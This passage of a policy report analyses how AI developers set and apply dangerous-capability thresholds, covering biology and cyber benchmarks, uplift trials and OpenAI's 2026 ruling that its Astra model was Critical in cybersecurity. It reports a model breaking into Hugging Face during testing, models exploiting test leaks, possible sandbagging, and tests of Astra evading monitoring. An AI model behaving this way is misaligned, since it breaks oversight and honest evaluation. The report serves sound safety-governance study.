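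OpenAI could find out whether refusals hide correct answers by giving the same questions to a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse dangerous requests. It used such a version in its tests for the Critical level. The two versions may differ slightly in ability, but that would cause less error than assuming that every refusal hides a correct answer.

Overcounting is the safer mistake, since it leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones. But it also lets a model score higher by refusing more, and a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100 per cent. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. The adjusted score is therefore a poor guide to how fast models are improving.

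Sampling error matters for ProtocolQA as well. Astra's adjusted score of 45 per cent corresponds to 49 correct answers out of 108, with an interval of about 36 to 55 per cent. The cutoff of 54 per cent falls just inside that interval, so even on the one test it failed, Astra was not clearly below the cutoff.

### Cutoffs for the Critical level

OpenAI thinks one obstacle to reaching its Critical level is designing a new threat, so its tests measure how well a model predicts the results of real experiments on proteins and viruses. Three of the four tests are new and use unpublished data, which the model cannot have seen in training.

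| What the model predicts | Cutoff | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain viruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

For each of the new tests, OpenAI writes that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult." It chose the cutoffs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a simpler prediction method as a reference. The first test is older, and its cutoff comes from the advice of experts inside and outside the company.

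This is difficult partly because OpenAI has no expert scores to use as a reference. A biologist who wanted these results would normally run the experiment rather than predict them. The tasks are also deliberately kept some distance from anything dangerous. The evolution test, for example, uses viruses that infect only bacteria. The 14 experts therefore had to judge how well a model would need to predict fairly harmless results before it could help someone design something harmful.

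The experts' answers are opinions about a capability that no model has yet shown. It would be useful to know how much they disagreed, because a cutoff of 0.60 deserves more trust if nearly all of them chose a number close to it than if half chose 0.40 and half chose 0.80.

On the three new tests, OpenAI would have had to make the cutoffs about a third easier or more for Astra to cross any of them. Astra came closer on the virus-assembly test, where it would have exceeded a cutoff of 0.50, but it did no better there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. The decision not to treat Astra as Critical in biology therefore doesn't depend much on whether the experts chose exactly the right numbers. Their exact choice would matter much more for a later model that scored 0.58 on the protein test.

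### Contamination and saturation

A test stops being useful if the answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in using a different publicly known flaw that it had memorised. This takes skill, but it shows less about what the model could do with unfamiliar software. OpenAI built another version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

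Test designers can also give away answers by accident. OpenAI is retiring a protein test in which the model had to decide which of five candidates would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that exactly one was correct, but some versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the testing software that contained "single_true". The final model scored zero, so the leak did not inflate its result, but a higher score would have been hard to interpret.

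In a second test that OpenAI is retiring, models designed DNA sequences and another AI model graded them. A better score could mean either that the designs would work in a cell or that the model had learned to imitate the grader's mistakes. OpenAI wants to rely more on tests with laboratory results.

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be getting close, and it is considering retiring both. Astra exceeded the cutoff on three of the High tests, including these two. Without them, two High tests would remain, with Astra above the cutoff on one and below it on the other.

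Comparisons with experts have a similar limit. SecureBio found that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52 per cent on the virology test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Astra later scored 57.8 per cent under SecureBio's rules. Both models outscored all the experts, so they have the same percentile rank despite their different scores.

Developers also can't use a saturated test to rule out danger. While models did worse than experts, a developer could reasonably argue that they were unlikely to replace expert help. In a post published by METR (2026), an organizer of a laboratory trial with novices argues that models now beat experts on most biology tests, so the tests alone are no longer enough to assess the risk. Replacing the tests costs money. The post puts the cost of the virology test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a larger collection that includes ProtocolQA,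 at $2.9 million, and notes that models seem to beat most such tests within months.

### Scores inside and outside the policy

OpenAI defines its capability thresholds in its policy but gives the test scores that indicate them in each model's system card. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, originally planned to put scores in its policy. Its February 2025 draft listed tests with example cutoffs, including 15 per cent on the virology test and 50 per cent on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA.

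The best models of January 2025 already scored 35.4 per cent on the virology test. xAI could propose a lower figure because it apparently meant to test Grok with its safeguards in place. Under the draft, those safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. A model that refused every question would therefore score zero, the safest possible result, while OpenAI's adjustment would give it 100 per cent. Both rules make sense because xAI wanted to measure what Grok would tell users, while OpenAI wants to measure what its model could tell them if it didn't refuse.

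By December, only two numerical limits remained in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The policy still named the virology test and several others, but without cutoffs.

The honesty limit's precision can give a false sense of rigor. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time on MASK, the test used for the limit, would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the policy with the same limit, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

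The version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) in force since 30 June 2026 has no named tests or numerical cutoffs. It refers instead to risk tiers, a "margin of security" and an overall judgment based on all the evidence. This brings xAI closer to the rest of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the biological thresholds of six companies, all of them in words. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence and says it is still an open question how test results translate into risk.

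Including a test score in the policy lets outsiders see whether a company has kept to it, and makes it harder for the company to change the threshold unnoticed. But tests can stop being useful within months, and if the company has to keep revising its policy to replace them, readers may start to ignore the revisions. Leaving the scores out avoids that problem, but outsiders then see the threshold only after the company has tested the model. OpenAI published the cutoffs for its new Critical tests alongside Astra's results. The company says it was already working on replacements before it began testing Astra, but readers cannot check that it chose the cutoffs before it saw the scores.

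Medical researchers deal with this by publicly registering their main measure before a trial. Developers could register their cutoffs the same way, perhaps a few weeks before testing, without having to put them in the policy. They could withhold the questions and publish only the name of the test, the cutoff and the rule for scoring refusals.

### Trials with novices

To find out whether a high score predicts real help, researchers can compare novices given access to AI models with novices who have only the internet. Zhang and colleagues did this on screen, with 57 people and eight sets of biology problems. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a problem.

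With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. On the virology test, scores rose from 5.1 per cent to 27.7 per cent, above the experts' average of about 22 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with access to AI. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Even on the virology test, the novices scored 27.7 per cent, below OpenAI's cutoff of 31 per cent. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a beginner would do with its help.

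The largest trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus.

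The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent to do so with AI and 12 per cent without it. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

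This doesn't show that the models were no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

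In the worked example of a biological attack, society would tolerate a model that made success up to 1.5 times as likely. The trial's result isn't directly comparable with that limit, because its tasks are much easier than an attack. Still, the trial's interval extends well to either side of 1.5, so the developer in the example could not have used even the largest experiment of its kind to determine whether its model was acceptable.

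The participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, well above the usual cutoff of the 80th percentile. Yet access to it did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, at least not in eight weeks. This supports treating the cutoff as an early warning. OpenAI allows for this, saying that more laboratory trials may change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

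Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the larger effect on screen can't be due to better models. The effect was probably smaller in the laboratory partly because laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have analyzed photographs of their samples.

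A determined attacker might do better than these volunteers by practicing longer or using software built around the models. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The two effects are also not directly comparable, because one concerns answers on a screen and the other concerns living cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about uplift studies in general. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and reporting results for each kind of user. State programs may gain less in relative terms because they start with more skill, but a small improvement in their abilities could matter more.

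Some developers run smaller trials of their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, with help from either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. The company treats the trial as one piece of evidence and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

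Large trials take too long to run before every release. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. The organizer who wrote for METR proposes running a trial of several models about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which companies of this size can afford, and the organizer considers finding skilled staff the harder problem.

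After several such trials, developers could begin to plot how test scores relate to measured help, which they cannot do now. But they would get only two new sets of results a year, and they would need different trials for teams of experts. The proposal also depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a trial goes badly. A company can do that if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

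## Deciding when the evidence is not conclusive

A developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before it can know for certain. A low score shows only that the testers did not bring out the ability. OpenAI treats its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training, extra software or more time might bring out more. When its experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser, the model took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A model might also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect this reliably.

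A high score can also overstate the danger. This may have happened in the laboratory trial where AI models that outscored most virologists gave novices little measurable help. A model could therefore become dangerous at a score above or below the developer's cutoff.

More testing reduces the doubt, but it takes time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. Testing can also be dangerous, because testers often switch off safeguards to see a model's full ability. OpenAI's production safeguards were off when one of its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A developer therefore needs a rule for what to do while it is still unsure.

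### Safety margins

The simplest rule is to act early. The developer estimates the score at which a model would become dangerous, then subtracts an allowance for whatever its tests may miss. For example, a developer might think that danger begins at 70 points on some test. It has found that outsiders with better tools usually get 8 points more out of a model than its own testers do, and that models gain about 7 points between one round of testing and the next. It should then act at:

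70 − 8 − 7 = 55 points

If models began to gain 15 points between rounds, the developer would have to act at 47 or test about twice as often.

The developer can check both allowances against experience with earlier models. The estimate that danger begins at 70 is weaker, because nobody has observed the score at which serious harm begins. If danger begins at 50, a developer that acts at 55 is too late despite its margin. Anthropic once stated a numerical margin but later dropped it.

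The size of the margin also depends on who else might use the model. Google notes that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability, so its tests have to be conservative. But it does not expect anyone to work much harder than Google at using AI to speed up AI research, so the allowance for outsiders can be smaller for that threshold. Google can also look at how much its models already speed up its own work.

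### Alert levels

Google's alert thresholds, which provide its safety margin, are supposed to flag any model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The alert threshold should therefore be lower when the gap between assessments is long.

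When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and then draws up a response plan. Most plans will center on safeguards, but if Google decides the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may raise the alert threshold instead. It can also lower the threshold or test more often if models are improving too fast for the existing margin.

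Staff will learn to ignore an alert that goes off too early, so a company needs some way to correct it. But if the company can raise the alert threshold after seeing a model's score, it loses much of the benefit of setting it in advance. The company could apply the new threshold only to the next model, and finish the response plan for the current model under the old threshold.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

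A margin gives the developer time to look more closely, but the closer look may not settle the question either. Anthropic's policy in 2025 covered this case by requiring stronger protections both when a model reached a capability threshold and when the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Without the second condition, a company could have avoided those protections by testing slowly.

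Google's rules for accepting risk are less clear about inconclusive assessments. They cover models that an assessment indicates have reached a level and models that it indicates have not. When an assessment indicates neither, Google has to use its judgment, except at its tracked level for misalignment, where the definition itself covers uncertain cases.

Nobody can completely rule out a capability, so a strict reading of the rule would apply to almost every model. Developers do not read it that strictly. OpenAI, for example, decided that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests behind that decision, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, or 78 per cent, which was below the company's cutoff. With so few bugs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 63 to 88 per cent. This test could rule out the High level with that confidence only if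 the cutoff were above 88 per cent.

To apply the rule consistently, a developer has to decide how unlikely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before treating the model as safe.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The answer depends on the costs of two mistakes. A false alarm means applying safeguards to a model that did not need them, and a miss means failing to apply them to a model that did. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The expected costs are:

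if the developer acts: (1 − p) × F

if it does not act: p × M

Acting is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the developer should act when the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If a miss costs only 9, it should wait until the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The unit doesn't matter, because the result depends only on the ratio between the two costs. For a model with a 5 per cent chance of being over the threshold, the two cases lead to opposite decisions:

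| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above | Expected cost of acting at 5% | Expected cost of not acting at 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Act |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Do not act |

Two people could therefore agree completely about what the tests show and still disagree about whether to apply safeguards.

People are likely to disagree about the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to protect a model that has crossed a threshold, because such a model will not necessarily cause a disaster. Suppose a false alarm would cost $50 million in delays and lost sales, and the feared attack would do $500 billion of damage. If an unprotected model over the threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the attack, a miss costs $500 million on average, and the developer should act once the probability that the model is over the threshold reaches about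 9 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 100, a miss costs $5 billion on average, and the developer should act at about 1 per cent. There is no record of such attacks to show which chance is closer to the truth.

The developer also bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the public suffers most of the damage from a miss. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 99, of which only 9 would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that considers only its own interests will wait for a probability of 10 per cent, while the public would want it to act at 1 per cent.

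But a false alarm can harm the public too. If a hospital's security team cannot use a model to find flaws in its systems, criminals may find them first. Someone who worries most about this will give more weight to false alarms than someone who worries most about criminals using the model.

The probability is also disputed. Converting test scores into a probability requires expert judgment, and the experts who know the model best often work for the company that would lose money from the delay.

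The formula also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only half the damage, acting saves 49.5 rather than 99, and the developer should act at about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Responses that cause greater losses need stronger evidence. If a filter would prevent the damage at a loss of 1, a 1 per cent chance is enough to justify it. If only a halt in development would prevent the damage, at a loss of 20, the chance has to exceed about 17 per cent. A developer can therefore reasonably begin with minor, reversible precautions on a slight suspicion and add more disruptive ones as the evidence grows.

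### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. Those protections were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold not to need stronger protections. But that model had improved at some stand-in tasks for biological weapons, and the company expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold. It began preparing the protections early, partly to have them ready and partly because it expected to need several attempts to get them right.

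The evidence on Opus 4 was worrying but inconclusive. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. It also behaved more concerningly when experts deliberately sought dangerous help from it, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 protections because it had improved less.

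The evidence did not show that Opus 4 could help a science graduate make a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer argue, as it had for Sonnet 3.7, that the model was far below the threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next set of protections.

Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. The classifiers initially covered biological weapons only, which are part of what the threshold covers. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found reliable ways around them. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes theft harder because the weights are a very large file.

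A false alarm would have had fairly minor consequences. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add a moderate amount of computing and to block some legitimate questions, but vetted users could get exemptions, and Anthropic could remove the protections if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Even a small chance that Opus 4 was dangerous therefore justified the decision. But Anthropic had the protections ready and could launch the model with them in place, so the case is weak evidence of whether a company would follow the rule if that meant a long delay.

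The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published just before Opus 4 launched, accused the company of retreating from earlier promises and pointed out that such policies were voluntary. The "not yet determined" rule was also voluntary. Anthropic followed it with Opus 4, but no American law on frontier AI required the company to do so.

### The August finding on Astra

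OpenAI faced a more consequential decision with Astra. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. Its announcement the next day described "significant advancements" in cybersecurity and autonomous programming but included no scores, and outsiders could not tell how likely the company thought it was that Astra had reached the Critical level.

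According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cybersecurity concerns.

Some of the restrictions began before the Astra finding, in response to the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company's two-week training pause also followed the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Astra finding by monitoring all work in which Astra used tools and applying its strictest security requirements to Astra and to other cybersecurity work.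 On 18 August, a significant number of projects were still on hold until they met those requirements, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety research. On 28 August, it restarted the large training run it had been holding back, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI has also used a version of the "cannot rule out" rule in its daily monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, though this varies a lot between projects. This is one of the few published figures for the cost of a safety precaution.

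These measures stopped short of the halt that OpenAI's 2025 framework prescribes for Critical models, because the company continued the Astra work that met its new requirements. It had not yet decided whether Astra was Critical, so a partial pause was defensible. But the company was also working out the safeguards for Critical models while developing the first one. Most of the framework it was following dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

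### The September ruling

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to decide that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence because of contamination. On the newer version of the test, which contains 20 serious flaws, Astra took full control of the target software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had told it about.

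The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 assistant agents. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra first succeeded in attacking a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of it lacked some of the usual protections. They then had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

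The security company Irregular, which tested Astra independently, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found severe flaws, including one that would let a stranger read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

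One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires a model to break into "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described only two such attacks in detail, and it withheld the names of the products because their users might still be at risk. A strict assessor could have argued that two attacks did not amount to "many", cited Irregular's results and rated Astra High rather than Critical.

There was a case for caution even without that argument, because a model that can defeat a major browser and an operating system in less than two days each has more than a slight chance of defeating other well-protected systems. OpenAI had also started to apply stricter controls 25 days earlier, when it was still unsure, so the ruling confirmed a precaution that was already in place.

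### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the ruling, because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the main ones, including stronger training against attempts to trick the model and a monitoring system that looks for unauthorized actions. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through the Daybreak Blue program.

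These limits also affect people with good intentions. Defenders often write a small demonstration attack to find out whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92 per cent of such tasks with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4 per cent without it. A legitimate security team outside the program therefore loses nearly all of this help. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security.

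The monitoring can still miss things. OpenAI does not apply it to one of the interfaces programmers use to access Astra, and cannot automatically pause the model on some other requests. Even where the monitoring works, a harmful action may happen before the system intervenes.

In TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, several security specialists thought OpenAI had released Astra too soon and questioned whether the company had tested the model's reasoning and its own monitoring well enough. Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security argued that a model's written reasoning, which many organizations use to check what it is doing, is becoming less reliable with every release.

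Some of these critics work for companies that sell security products. OpenAI's most worrying results also came mainly from tests in which the company pushed Astra to evade monitoring, and in other tests the model was less likely than Sol to break security rules. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and the company was relying on monitoring as a second layer of protection if the model misbehaved. Less effective monitoring weakens the case for release, even if the model usually behaves well.

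At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor them fell "beyond a certain level". That promise creates another threshold, which OpenAI will need to define before anyone can tell whether a model has crossed it.

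## Who sets the threshold and who checks the decision

OpenAI wrote the threshold that Astra crossed, ran most of the tests, ruled on the results and then judged its safeguards good enough for release. Other developers work similarly. A company's interests can influence each of these steps, and the history of limits on workplace chemicals suggests that this can happen even when an independent body sets the limit.

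### The ACGIH's limits

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association, despite its name. It reserved full membership for specialists in government and universities. Since the 1940s it has published a list of threshold limit values, which are concentrations of substances in workplace air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The list had no legal force, but governments in many countries copied it. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 values from the 1968 list as American law.

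Many of the limits OSHA copied in 1971 still apply. The agency tried to update several hundred of them at once in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out the new limits in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance, as the benzene ruling required.

In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem reported that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the ACGIH's limits for 104 of the roughly 600 substances on its list. For 15 of those 104, the ACGIH's committee cited nothing else. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies of the communications but mostly failed to get them. They also found that since 1970 the committee had listed some corporate employees as consultants and given them the main responsibility for limits on chemicals made by their own employers, which included Dow and DuPont.

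Outsiders could not check the unpublished data, and the people who interpreted it worked for companies that would have to pay for a stricter limit. Any particular limit may still have been right, since a manufacturer often knows more about its own chemical than anyone else does, and unpublished data can be good.

Two years later, in *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), S. A. Roach and S. M. Rappaport tested the limits against the human studies that the committee had cited in 1976. They found 158 sets of data that gave both an exposure and the share of people who suffered ill effects. Almost nobody should suffer ill effects at or below a true threshold, but only 11 of the data sets at or below the limit showed none, and in 8 others everyone was affected. The limits had little relation to how many people suffered, but they closely matched the exposures measured in the studies. Another 72 sets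 of data, from the 1986 documentation, showed a similar pattern. Roach and Rappaport concluded that these limits reflected what the committee thought industry could achieve.

Part of that match may be innocent, because a committee considering a limit of 10 ppm will look for studies done at about 10 ppm, and factories try to keep exposures close to whatever limit already applies. The ill effects at or below the limits are harder to explain away, though some may have been as mild as sore eyes.

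The ACGIH's board published a rebuttal, *Threshold Limit Values: A More Balanced Appraisal* (1990). The association maintains that its values are guidelines for trained hygienists rather than fine lines between safe and dangerous air, and that governments should not simply turn them into law. In a 2002 statement, it added that its committees consider only health, not cost or feasibility. But the disclaimer did not help workers whose governments had already copied the values, and a description of committee practice in 2002 does not explain the data from 1976.

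Anthropic's plans for its own safeguards also reflect what the company thinks it can manage, but it publishes them alongside its more demanding recommendations for the industry, so readers can compare the two. The ACGIH's list gave only a single number, and readers could not tell how much of it was based on medical considerations and how much on engineering ones.

### Who decides inside the companies

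Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's 2025 framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework assign the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a model crossed a threshold? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | No person or body named |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
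| Should the text change? | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | No person or body named |

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They normally inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors.

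Anthropic makes an exception when its decision relies heavily on marginal risk. If the company admits that the industry as a whole is creating high risk, but wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, the Board and the Trust must both approve the report. The extra check is sensible because almost any company can argue that its own contribution is small. But it applies only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, and Anthropic does not specify who judges that. The two executives can also avoid the check by concluding that the total risk is low.

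Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves decisions under it, proposes changes to it and receives reports that someone has broken it. The officer will therefore know the policy thoroughly, but few colleagues will be in a position to overrule the officer's reading of it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report breaches anonymously and take complaints about the officer to a member of the Board. The company also promises not to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, and it shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them. Before July 2026, it had promised to share these reports with all staff who had regular clearance.

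OpenAI separates the ruling on a threshold from the decision to accept the risk. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from different parts of the company, approves the threat models, rules on whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject those recommendations, but a Board committee oversees the decisions and the Board may reverse them. This arrangement has an advantage over Anthropic's, because a chief executive who wants to release a model against the panel's advice has to overrule colleagues who have already taken a position, although those colleagues still work for the chief executive.

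Anthropic requires more people to agree before it changes its policy, but it rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and then revised it four more times by July. Until 2024, its Board also approved the tests in advance. Anthropic ended this because the most accurate tests changed too often. That explanation is reasonable, but the Board lost its say over one of the steps where a favorable reading is easiest. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the policy ultimately depends on trust because the company can change its contents at any time. He still expects it to influence what Anthropic does, mainly through its regular risk reports and the points at which senior people can veto a decision.

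Written decision rights are also of limited use if the people who hold them are careless. David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card, resigned from OpenAI in the fall of 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy had to change their culture, which goes deeper than particular rules or new laws.

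### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can check a company's decision only if they see the evidence behind it. ITmedia (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

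METR published its review of that argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but did neither. Its comments led only to small changes of wording and method that did not alter METR's conclusions.

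METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (the training meant to make models behave as intended). METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

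This qualified endorsement will not last. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, every improvement in its capabilities weakens the case that it is safe. If the developer could rely on its monitoring, that reason for confidence would also apply to the next model.

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports reached mixed verdicts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed again but disputed several supporting claims. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), however, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has therefore been willing to criticize Anthropic's reasoning in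 public, but nobody yet knows how either organization would behave if METR concluded that the risk was unacceptably high.

### The November reviews and the redactions

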